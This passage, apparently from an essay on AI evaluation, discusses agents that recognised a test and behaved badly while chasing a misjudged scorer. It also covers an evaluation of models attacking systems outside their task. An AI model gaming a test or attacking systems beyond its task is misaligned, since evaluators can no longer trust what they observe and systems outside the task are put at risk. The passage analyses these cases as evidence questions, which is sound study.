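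The July agents also knew they were in a test, yet they behaved very badly. Recognising the test made them look for what would satisfy the scorer, and they were wrong about the scorer. So it isn't always safe to assume that models behave better under test than elsewhere, because their behaviour depends on what they think the test rewards.

OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI supplies with its coding product. The result is reassuring about the product. But because those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, the result is weaker evidence that the model cares about doing so, just as the bus company's order would weaken Ines's evidence that its program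 was kind.
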